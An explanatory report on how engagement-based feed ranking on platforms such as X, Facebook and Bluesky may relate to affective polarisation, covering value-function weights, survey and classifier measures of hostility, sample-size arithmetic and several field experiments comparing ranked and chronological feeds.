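# Recommender systems, affective polarisation, and the trade-off between engagement and content quality

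## What is affective polarisation, and how does a feed decide what to show?

Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other political side. A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the videos on a video site's front page. On most large social media platforms, the recommender mainly promotes posts that the user is likely to react to, and critics suspect that this makes political opponents dislike each other more.

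### Disliking the other side

Dislike of the other side differs from disagreement over policy, which political scientists usually call ideological polarisation. Two neighbours can want very different tax rates and still get along, or agree on nearly every policy and distrust each other because one votes Republican and the other votes Democrat. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a large field experiment with altered feeds, treat disagreement as a basic feature of democracy that need not do harm. They see a problem when it hardens into strong loyalty to one's own group and hostility to the other. They connect that hostility with political intolerance, lower social trust, weaker support for democratic norms and more difficulty compromising. They also cite work linking it to political violence, but acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence of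 a link to violence or to support for undemocratic norms. Reducing partisan hostility may therefore be worthwhile even if it does little to protect democracy.

Researchers often measure this dislike with the feeling thermometer, a survey question asking how warmly someone feels towards a group, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The thermometer gap is a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other party. A Democrat who gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 25 has a gap of 50. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap in the United States has grown by an average of about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. This figure does not separate colder feelings towards opponents from warmer feelings towards one's own side, since either would widen the gap. They report that polarisation has also been rising over the long term in other countries but give no rates, so it is unclear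 whether the American rise is unusually fast.

Affective polarisation had already been rising for decades when Twitter (now X) and Instagram began ranking their feeds by predicted engagement in 2016. Engagement means any recorded action on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a survey of industry practice by academics and platform staff, gives the date of both changes. Such ranking cannot have started the rise, but it could have sped it up.

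### How a post reaches the screen

A large platform may have billions of items to choose from. In *Better Feeds*, a guide for platforms and policymakers, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) divide the selection process into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then picks a manageable number of plausible items, using methods that need little computation because the pool is so large. Ranking scores each candidate for a particular user and context, and a final stage adjusts the order to serve other goals, such as variety.

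X has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so outsiders can trace these stages in some detail. The version dated 15 May (X, 2026) draws candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search across everyone else's posts. For the search, one neural network turns the user's characteristics and past engagement into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a similar list, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts or with muted keywords.

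The remaining posts go to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will take various actions. X lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, lingering over the post, following the author, tapping "not interested", blocking the author and reporting the post. The system combines these estimates into one score per post, sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones and runs a final check for spam, violent content and deleted posts.

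In August 2026 X released more, including the model's configuration and details of its filters, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author went through that code with the help of AI, reports that the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35. It selects extra posts because some will fail the visibility check that follows ranking. By the August release, the model was making about sixty predictions per post.

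X adapted its transformer from Grok-1, a language model that the company xAI had released openly, and X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. The ranker takes in a user's engagement history and the candidate posts, then estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each post. It does not give an opinion of the posts, as a chatbot might, and none of the fifteen actions that X lists amounts to a judgement that a post is accurate or fair. A separate service judges content by classifying posts by category and checking them for spam and rule-breaking.

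Meta has disclosed less. Its page *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, covers the posts that Facebook suggests from pages and groups a user may not follow. The sequence is much the same. The system gathers public posts that meet the rules, collects signals about them, predicts the user's reactions and ranks the posts. Its predictions include how long the user will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it, take a screenshot, or tap "Show more" if offered the button. Meta writes that posts with more predicted "value" for the user appear higher, and also that its models help select the content users are most likely to engage with. The page gives no weights and does not mention language models.

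Cunningham and colleagues' account of YouTube relies on material from 2012 to 2021. In 2012 the company switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but over the longer run more users kept coming back. YouTube later asked some viewers what they thought of a video, trained a neural network to predict how everyone else would have answered, and used those predictions in ranking as well.

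### One formula, three posts

The step that matters most for polarisation is the one that turns many predictions into a single score. The formula for it is the value function. In its simplest form, which X uses as its starting point, it multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

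Suppose a platform predicts only likes and replies, and gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. It has three posts to rank for one user. All the numbers are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| B: an attack on the other party | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46 |
| C: a fair account of a local dispute | 0.07 | 0.015 | 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22 |

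The attack ranks first by a wide margin, although it is the least likely of the three to get a like. Replies contribute 0.40 of its score of 0.46. With a reply weight of 1, the photo would lead with 0.11, followed by the attack with 0.10 and the local dispute with 0.085. The attack moves into first place once the reply weight exceeds about 1.3.

This imaginary platform promotes political attacks even though nobody there set out to do so. Someone decided that replies were valuable, perhaps to encourage conversation, and the user happened to be inclined to reply to attacks. The formula also doesn't account for what a reply contains. Moehring and colleagues point out that people comment both on items they like and on items they dislike, so a comment alone doesn't clearly show what someone wants to see. Whether real feeds behave like the example is an empirical question, though Stanford HAI's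 *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which X's feed treated outrage as a sign of interest.

The ten-to-one ratio is realistic. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's August 2026 code gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply a weight of 5 and copying a post's link a weight of 20. Social Media Today, drawing on reporting by Business Insider, gave the same figures for replies and copied links. The reply weight could rise to 20 for an original post by someone with whom the user shares a mutual follow.

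Some weights are negative. A report has a weight of −234, while a like has a weight of 0.5. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that the person looking at the feed will take that action, not the number of people who have already taken it, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as some people have concluded. If a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the post's score and the report subtracts about 0.023. Reports are so rare that they need a huge weight to have any effect. A platform's priorities therefore cannot be read directly from its weights, because a large weight may reflect how much the company cares about an action or merely how seldom people take it.

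X's code then adjusts the sum to get the final score. It multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and that of the third by 0.4375, so that one account does not fill the screen. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. If the attack in the example came from such an account and the other two posts came from accounts the user follows, the attack's score would drop to 0.345, but it would still come first.

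All these numbers go out of date quickly. When Twitter first released its ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute warned in an analysis that platforms often change their weights, and X has continued to do so. Mick, an X user who follows each release with the help of an AI model, found in December 2026 that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). He also found new labels for posts that bait people into replying. According to X, predicted replies no longer count towards a post's rank in the feed if it has the reply label. This would remove the term that raised post B's rank, if a classifier labelled B as bait. Mick could not confirm that X had switched this on. His reading of the large codebase is unofficial, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

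### What the platform is after

People often say that platforms "maximise engagement", and platform employees often deny it. Some of the dispute comes from conflating different measures. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish engagement with individual items from retention, which is whether a user keeps coming back, counted in sessions or active days. Someone who clicks on many items in a week may still delete the app afterwards.

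Platforms also use quality scores, which, unlike either of these measures, rate the item itself as better or worse regardless of who is viewing it. They might rate how informative or toxic it is, or how likely it is to be spam. Some scores come from paid raters, some from classifiers trained on the raters' labels, and some from simple rules, such as a penalty for links to a particular website. In the example, the three posts' chances of a like or a reply would vary between users, but post B's toxicity score would be the same for everyone. Item-level surveys fall somewhere in between, since they ask a user about one item, such as whether it was worth their time. Predicted answers can go into the value function alongside likes and replies. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind the survey paper by Cunningham and colleagues already used such questions, though one reported a correlation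 of only around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

A company can also maximise something at different levels. Cunningham and colleagues separate four:

- the goals of the whole company or a team, such as daily users or revenue;
- a team's targets over six to twelve months, measured against a holdout, a random group of users who do not get the new features;
- the results that decide whether to launch a change, usually after a test of one or two weeks;
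- the terms in the value function.

On TikTok, for example, the key metrics are retention and time spent, according to Moehring and colleagues, while the ranker predicts likes, comments and watching.

Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on policy at Instagram, argue in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that a focus on engagement misses the complexity of these systems. They write that Instagram aims to create value for users, not to keep them on the platform for as long as possible, and that it uses surveys and bars some sensationalist content from recommendation however much engagement it attracts. The company can have these goals even if its ranking formula still relies mainly on predicted reactions. Sincere goals also would not determine which weights to use. Platforms would often like to know which weights bring the most users back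 in the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find out. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and data from ordinary use mix the effect of the ranking with differences between users. A company could therefore want content that people value and still end up with weights that rank post B first.

### From the formula to feelings

The suspicion is that those weights increase polarisation by changing which posts people see. Seeing more attacks on the other party, or more attacks by it, would make people feel colder towards it. When an attack reaches many people, its author and everyone watching would also learn what to post next. Arcamona and colleagues, writing from the industry's side, acknowledge that ranking can influence "what type of content gets created in the first place".

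Any of these links could fail while the others hold. A feed might show many attacks to people whose opinion of the other party is too settled to change, or posts might shift feelings in a laboratory but make up too little of people's feeds to matter. Each link therefore needs its own evidence. Researchers can test the effect on exposure by comparing what people see in a ranked feed with what they would have seen in a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. They have to change the feeds of randomly chosen people and then ask them about the other party to learn about feelings. They would still learn little about creators from such an experiment, even a good one, because creators have no reason to write differently while nearly all of their audience still gets the old ranking.

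## How can affective polarisation be measured, in people and in posts?

To find out whether a feed changes how people feel about the other party, researchers need a measure that picks up small changes. Surveys are the most direct option, but they are slow and many people ignore them. Software can score a post for hostility almost instantly, so researchers and platforms also use these scores as a substitute, although they don't measure how hostile the reader is.

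### Asking people

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues asked participants to rate each party's voters on a feeling thermometer, where 50 is neutral. Participants who did not identify with a party said which one they felt closer to, and that party counted as their own side. The average gap between ratings of the two sides was about 40 degrees, with a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of about 35.

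Subtracting one rating from the other cancels out much of some people's tendency to rate everybody high or everybody low. But it also hides which feeling changed. Suppose a woman rates her own party 75 and the other party 25, and the gap later falls from 50 to 40. She may have warmed to the other party (75 and 35) or cooled towards her own (65 and 25). She may even have moved to 45 and 5, in which case she counts as less polarised although she likes the other party less than before. Anyone reporting a change in the gap should therefore report both ratings.

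The altered feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. Roughly half of the change in the researchers' wider polarisation index came from people cooling towards their own side, though neither half was statistically significant alone. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a ten-day experiment on X, reported a change of about two degrees, but only in warmth towards the other party. Stray and colleagues present the two figures together, although the first is a change in the gap between two ratings and the second is a change in a single rating.

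Researchers also ask about social distance, meaning how willing people are to have political opponents in their lives. Stray and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how comfortable they were having friends from each party. Other researchers ask about having neighbours from the other party, or about a son or daughter marrying someone from it. For trait ratings, participants rate how well words such as "honest", "intelligent" or "selfish" describe a party's supporters.

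These questions are not fully interchangeable. Druckman and Levendusky (2019), in *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization?*, found that thermometer and trait ratings are closely correlated, while social distance is more distinct. That seems plausible, since someone can rate Republicans at 20 on the thermometer and still get on well with the Republican next door. They also found that people who answer questions about "the other party" tend to have politicians in mind more than ordinary voters, and that people dislike the politicians more. A survey about parties can therefore make neighbours seem more hostile to each other than they are.

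It is therefore worth checking how the questions are worded before comparing two studies. Stray and colleagues' questionnaire specified "voters", while the in-feed questions from Piccardi and colleagues referred to "Republicans" or "Democrats", which could mean voters or politicians.

In countries with many parties, there is no single "other side". One common measure subtracts each rival party's rating from the rating of the person's own party and averages the differences, giving larger parties more weight. Suppose a voter gives her own party 80, a rival with 30 per cent of the vote 60, and a rival with 10 per cent of the vote 10. The differences are 20 and 70. A plain average would be 45, but the weighted average is 32.5 because the party she rates lowest is small. Another measure is how widely a person's ratings spread across all the parties, which also works for people who like two parties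 about equally.

### How a platform could collect the answers

A platform could recruit a panel and put the same questions to the same people every few months. Stray and colleagues did this from outside the platforms, surveying people at sign-up (16,823 responses), just before the 2024 US presidential election (5,700) and just before the inauguration (3,739). Participants installed a browser extension that altered their feeds, but many removed it within days, possibly because they were confused about when they would get paid. A platform would not need an extension, but its panel would shrink too, and the people who stay may differ from those who leave.

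A survey question can also appear in the feed itself. Piccardi and colleagues showed a card that looked like a post with a yellow background and asked how the user felt about the other party "at the moment". Users answered on a slider with no starting position or displayed number, so that neither would influence them. After each answer, no question of the same type appeared for at least ten minutes, and the chance of another survey that day halved. The median participant answered 9 to 11 of these thermometer questions in ten days. Stray and colleagues' trial showed one of five questions about once a week, and so few people responded that the in-feed answers showed no significant effects.

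Answers to in-feed surveys partly measure a passing mood. In one of Piccardi and colleagues' two experiments, the control group saw the survey card directly after a hostile post, while the treatment group saw the card without that post. Some of the difference between the groups may be irritation that wears off within the hour. A survey on the day after the experiment avoids this problem. Its estimate was smaller, but the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

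With either method, a platform needs a comparison group, because an election campaign or a scandal can move everyone's ratings by more than any change to a feed would. A rise in hostility after a product launch is therefore weak evidence about the product's effect. The platform can keep some users on the old ranking, as a holdout, then ask them and users with the new ranking the same question in the same week and compare the averages. The news affects both groups alike, so its effect cancels out. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a changed algorithm, so the holdout has to last far longer than a typical launch test.

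### Stray's proposal

Jonathan Stray, who later led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, proposed in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021) that platforms continuously monitor polarisation with measures such as the feeling thermometer and use the results to evaluate product features. He doubted that any fixed remedy, such as showing people more opposing views, would work everywhere a large platform operates. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, he said that platforms were "flying blind" and that the managers who make product decisions should look at polarisation outcomes.

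Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023), in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, explain why it is reasonable to start measuring affective polarisation. In the theories of conflict they review, people come to see the other side as immoral and threatening long before anyone resorts to violence, so a platform that waits for violence before measuring anything misses most of the process. They recommend developing the guidelines and metrics in public, partly because platforms have little business incentive to develop them on their own.

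The more ambitious part of Stray's proposal is to make polarisation a ranking objective. A platform would build models to predict how a particular item would affect a particular person's feelings, and rank items accordingly. Stray argues that a system optimising for engagement may learn to stoke division, and that a polarisation term in the value function would counteract this. He also called the idea "kind of a scary thought". *Designing recommender systems to depolarize* warns in its abstract that any metric may do harm once it becomes an optimisation target.

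Monitoring looks feasible, but predicting the effect of single items is much harder. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 met the researchers' definition of hostile. Removing about nine-tenths of the hostile posts for a week made people roughly two degrees warmer towards the other party. If each removed post had an equal effect, that effect would be about 0.02 of a degree. This is too small to detect in one person's survey answers, so a model would have to learn it from differences across enormous numbers of people. At least one platform in Cunningham and colleagues' survey struggled with the easier task of predicting users' answers to questions about single items.

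### Why small effects need large samples

The effects of a whole feed are also small compared with how much people differ. If the gap has an SD of 35 degrees, an effect of 0.03 SD is about one degree. Some people in each group will have gaps near zero and others gaps of 80 degrees or more, so chance alone can easily make two random groups differ by a degree.

The number of people needed follows from two facts. With *n* people in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*), measured in SDs. The standard error is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing the usual 5 per cent significance test (80 per cent power), the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. If *d* is the effect in SDs, this gives

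*n* = 2 × (2.8 / *d*)²

For an effect of 0.03 SD, *n* is about 17,400 people per group, or nearly 35,000 in all. Because *d* is squared, an effect ten times as large would need only about 174 per group.

A baseline survey can reduce these numbers a lot. Most of the spread comes from lasting differences between people, which a researcher can adjust for if everyone answered the same question before the experiment. If the earlier and later answers correlate at *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*².

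| Correlation between baseline and final answers | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0 (or no baseline) | 17,400 |
| 0.5 | 13,100 |
| 0.7 | 8,900 |
| 0.8 | 6,300 |
| 0.9 | 3,300 |

Once a person's earlier answer to a survey question is known, other background information adds little. Piccardi and colleagues had planned to adjust their follow-up results for any useful characteristics selected by a statistical procedure, and it selected only the answer to the same question in the first survey.

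Even so, both experiments were somewhat small for the effects they were trying to detect. Piccardi and colleagues based their target sample size on a pilot with 70 participants, and concluded that their final sample of 1,256 gave 95 per cent power to detect a two-degree effect. But the confidence intervals from their follow-up survey imply standard errors of 1.0 and 1.2 degrees, so a true two-degree effect would have reached significance only about half the time in the larger experiment and about 40 per cent of the time in the smaller. Their results did reach significance, but when power is this low, significant results tend to overstate the true effect.

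Even with 9,386 participants, Stray and colleagues estimated the thermometer gap with a standard error of about 0.8 degrees, so the smallest change they could reliably detect was about 2.2 degrees. To detect a one-degree change with the same design, they would have needed more than four times as many people. They gained precision by averaging the thermometer with the question about friends. The result for the combined index was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, while the result for neither question was significant by itself.

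The index also makes the units confusing. A fall of 1.5 degrees is about 0.042 SD of the thermometer gap, yet the researchers report a fall of 0.027 SD in the index. This is probably because they standardised each answer and then averaged the answers without rescaling the result, and an average usually has a smaller spread than its parts. Readers often compare studies in SDs, so they could take the effect to be a third smaller than it is on the thermometer.

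Outside researchers find such samples hard to get. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, and they believe they more or less exhausted the consumer market research industry's supply of participants for a few weeks. A platform could collect a sample far more easily. If one user in fifty answered a question in the feed, the platform would need to show it to about 1.7 million users to get 35,000 answers, which is a tiny share of Facebook's users. However, the users who answered might not resemble those who didn't.

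### Scoring posts for hostility

A ranking system has to order posts within about a second, so it can't wait for survey results, and each post's effect on its reader is too small to observe. Experimenters therefore choose a property of the text that they expect to influence affective polarisation and use software to score every post for it.

Piccardi and colleagues scored posts on eight factors, which they call antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, or AAPA:

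- partisan animosity, meaning dislike of the other party's supporters;
- support for undemocratic practices that benefit one's own party;
- support for violence against the other side;
- support for undemocratic candidates from one's own party;
- opposition to cooperation between the parties;
- distrust of people in general;
- social distance, meaning reluctance to have contact with the other party's supporters;
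- biased evaluation of politicised facts, meaning scepticism about facts that favour the other party's view of the world.

A fast classifier first picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, then labelled each of the eight factors as present or absent in each political post, based on the post's text, any quoted post and the preview of any linked article. Posts with at least four factors counted as AAPA content. Before the intervention, about a third of the posts participants viewed were political, and about a third of those were AAPA content, or roughly one in ten of all posts viewed.

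The threshold of four is based on the number of factors a post expresses, regardless of their severity. A post that only calls for violence scores one, the same as a post that only complains about the other party's voters. A call for violence will often express animosity too, but the problem is more than hypothetical because of how the factors cluster. Animosity, distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tended to appear together, which is enough to reach the threshold. Support for undemocratic practices, for violence and for undemocratic candidates formed another cluster, but a post that expressed only those three would not count as AAPA content.

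Piccardi and colleagues report that the model's scores correlate highly with human judgement, and that the model matches trained annotators about as well as the annotators match each other. That is a reasonable standard for a subjective task, but it means the scores also reflect the annotators' uncertainty about where criticism of a party ends and animosity begins.

### Scoring posts for toxicity and bridging

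The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a different tool, the Perspective API, in two of its five altered feeds. This service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, scores text on various attributes. It became well known for scoring toxicity, roughly whether a comment is so rude that it might drive people out of a discussion. Related attributes include insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Jigsaw later added experimental "bridging" attributes for qualities that might help people get along across a divide. Compassion means showing concern or support for other people's feelings. Curiosity means trying to clarify something or asking questions to understand a person or idea better. Reasoning means making specific, well-argued points without disrespect or provocation. The other bridging attributes are affinity, respect, nuance and personal stories.

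Jigsaw trained the bridging classifiers on human ratings of about 12,000 comments from sources such as Reddit, Wikipedia and The New York Times. Stray and colleagues report the classifiers' AUC on test data. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random comment that raters said had the attribute than to a random one they said lacked it. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ordering 1. The AUC was 0.97 for insults and identity attacks, 0.96 for respect, 0.91 for compassion, and 0.87 for curiosity and reasoning, so the hostile attributes were generally easier to recognise than the constructive ones.

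A classifier can have a good AUC without measuring what it is meant to measure. The nuance classifier scored 0.88, slightly better than those for curiosity or reasoning, but Stray and colleagues dropped it because it mostly detected comment length. Nuanced comments tend to be long, so length predicts the raters' judgements fairly well, but a feed that ranked comments by this score would have promoted long ones. They also dropped the scores for profanity and sexually explicit language because these too often flagged constructive posts.

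Jigsaw will run Perspective only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and will not directly help users move to another tool. It stopped taking requests for access in February. Anyone who wants to repeat the two Perspective-based feeds after the shutdown will have to use another classifier, and differences in the results could come from the classifier as much as from the feeds. Research with Perspective already had a similar problem, because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it and the scores shifted.

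### From a post's score to a reader's feelings

Even a perfect classifier would only describe the text of a post, whereas the eight AAPA factors were originally survey outcomes that measured people's attitudes. The classifier can detect partisan animosity that the author expressed, but the reader may share it, resent it, laugh at it or scroll past.

A post has the same score for every reader, but its effect can vary. If a Democrat's post insults Republican voters, one Democrat who reads it may feel encouraged to despise Republicans, while another may find the insult embarrassing and feel slightly warmer towards them. A Republican may conclude that Democrats despise people like him. The score can also miss the effects of posts that contain no hostility. A calm, accurate report of a politician's corruption might turn people against their party more than an insult would.

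There is some evidence that AAPA scores track effects on readers on average, since feelings shifted in the expected directions when Piccardi and colleagues reduced or increased people's exposure to high-scoring posts. This supports the score as a whole but does not show that all eight factors matter. In an exploratory analysis, only three predicted colder feelings towards the other party: partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation and biased evaluation of facts. The other five may have no effect, or some may appear too rarely for an experiment of this size to detect one.

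The designers of another feed in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimate how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. This comes closer to predicting readers' reactions, but the readers are imaginary averages, and the designers did not systematically validate the estimates. A reader can also find a post interesting without feeling better about the other party. The only real check is to change the feed, survey the readers and see whether the post scores and survey answers move together, and to repeat this as language and politics change.

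### When the substitute becomes the target

That check becomes more important once a platform ranks by the score, because ranking makes the score a less reliable measure. This happens partly even if nobody tries to game the score. A feed shows the few highest-scoring posts from a large pool, and these include a disproportionate number that the classifier has overrated. A classifier that is right about most posts can therefore be noticeably less accurate on the posts people see.

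Authors then adapt their posts to the ranking. If compassion brings reach, a campaign can phrase an attack as sympathy for the people the other party has fooled. If posts with four AAPA factors are penalised, authors can keep to three. Both changes would improve the platform's internal statistics without making readers less hostile.

The thermometer gap is a better target because it measures how readers feel, but a platform could still narrow it in unwelcome ways. It could make people colder towards their own party, remove all politics from the feed, or lower the average gap by annoying the most partisan users until they left. A platform that ranks by post scores can keep the survey out of the ranking formula and use it as an independent check. If toxicity falls for six months and the thermometer ratings of users and the holdout group stay the same, the score has stopped being a useful guide,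 or never was one. A platform that optimises for the thermometer gap itself needs another measure as its independent check.

The two ways of using a thermometer also differ in how much a platform has to know about its users. To monitor a ranking change, it needs answers from a random sample of willing people, grouped by which feed they had, and it can delete the names afterwards. Scoring posts requires no information about the reader's politics. But to predict how an item will affect an individual's feelings, a platform must estimate which side that person is on and how much they dislike the other, including for the great majority who never answered a survey. Unlike the participants in the experiments, ordinary users would not have volunteered this information or consented to its use, and European data protection law gives political opinions special protection. Even if the platform compiled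 these estimates only to reduce hostility, a record of how much each user dislikes the other side, and which posts would make it worse, would also be valuable to political campaigns and governments.

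## Does ranking by engagement favour hostile posts?

Ranking by engagement generally favours hostile posts. Researchers have compared it with a chronological feed on Twitter and on Bluesky, a smaller network that works in much the same way. On both, engagement ranking showed people more anger and political hostility. The evidence is less clear for Facebook, where the ranking formula also contains terms meant to demote low-quality posts.

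### Posts about the other side

Early research mostly looked at which posts spread. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed about 2.7 million tweets and Facebook posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to the author's own political side or to the other side, such as "leftist", "Republican" or a politician's name. Each extra word about the other side was associated with about 67 per cent more shares or retweets, after adjusting for factors such as the account's number of followers. The figure was 41 per cent for news outlets and 99 per cent for members of Congress. Words about the author's own side had no significant association with sharing on average, and each negative word was associated with an increase of only about 14 per cent. On Facebook, each word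 about the other side was also associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions.

These word counts measure whom a post is about, not whether it is hostile. For example, one of the most shared posts from the liberal outlets only announced that President Trump had been impeached. The study also could not separate the effect of the ranking from people's own tastes. A post may spread because the algorithm shows it to more people, or because followers of a partisan account enjoy reading about their opponents.

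The pattern also varies with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* covers July 2024, when a gunman tried to kill Trump and Joe Biden ended his campaign. It found that hostility to the other side was normally the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side became much more important immediately after threats to its leadership.

Rathje and colleagues suggest that a change Facebook made to its feed in 2018 may have promoted hostility, though they did not compare feeds from before and after it. In a post titled "Bringing People Closer Together", Facebook announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". In practice, the feed gave more weight to comments and reactions, and Rathje and colleagues found that posts about the other political side attracted unusually many of both. They also cite a New York Times report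 that posts users rated "bad for the world" got more engagement, and that Facebook decided against demoting them after engagement fell in a test.

### Twitter's feed in 2023

A better test holds constant whom people have chosen to follow. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

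Tweets from the ranked feed were more partisan than those from the chronological feed and expressed more animosity towards the tweet writer's political opponents, who could be on the reader's own side. Both differences were 0.24 SD. The difference in anger was larger, especially among political tweets. Positive numbers in the table mean that the ranked feed scored higher.

| Difference between the feeds, in SDs | All tweets | Political tweets |
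|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

After reading tweets from the ranked feed, users felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). They reported these feelings straight after each tweet, so the effect may have been brief. Users also reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier but less angry, because a platform would want its users to come back in a good mood.

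The last row of the table comes from a survey question about individual tweets. Users slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Even so, in Twitter's own experiments, the ranked feed had increased the time people spent on the site.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty the user had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but the improvement came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents. A Democrat would see fewer Republicans attacking Democrats, but about as many Democrats attacking Republicans. The researchers found no significant difference between this feed and Twitter's in how users felt about either side afterwards.

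A real platform might do better, since it could choose from thousands of tweets, whereas about half of this small pool came from the engagement ranking. The pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. Users could only answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so there were also many ties. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without animosity, instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility towards opponents and did not become more one-sided. Asking people what they want therefore seems to reduce the anger in a feed, but a platform that wants people to hear civil opponents may have to add that goal separately.

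The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and they had to consider every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past. But the main results did not depend on the participants' own judgements of hostility, since labels from the language model GPT-4 for the same tweets produced a similar pattern.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Milli and colleagues could observe Twitter's ranking but not control it. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds of their own, which allowed Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, to write the ranking themselves. They recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and randomly gave each person one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

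- The engagement-based feed started with the posts that had drawn the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week. It then picked those most similar to posts the participant had already engaged with.
- The chronological feed served as the control.
- The "diversified extremity" feed started from the engagement ranking but adjusted the order of political posts. It demoted toxic posts and posts by people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, and promoted constructive posts. The Perspective API provided the scores for toxicity and constructiveness.

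The engagement-based feed contained more outrage, politics and toxic political posts than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content rose the most, by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. The higher figure probably applies to outrage, since Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that participants with the engagement-based feed saw 57.3 per cent more political posts after the election.

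Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If the chronological feed had the same share, an increase of 57.3 per cent would mean about 39 political posts in every 100 instead of 25. Toxic posts are much rarer. In a simulation before the experiment, described in the published peer-review file, engagement ranking raised the toxic share by 48 per cent, from 2.9 to 4.3 posts in every 100. That is a large relative increase, but someone who reads 100 posts a day would see only one or two more toxic posts.

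The diversified extremity feed had less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based feed. Brady and colleagues programmed it to demote toxic political posts, so the fall in toxicity mainly shows that the code worked. The drop in outrage is more informative. Kellogg Insight is therefore not quite right to present both as by-products of reducing the loudest users' prominence and to say that the algorithm made no judgement about content. A peer reviewer of a draft of the paper also pointed out that the feed served fewer constructive posts than the engagement-based feed, although the researchers had designed it to promote them.

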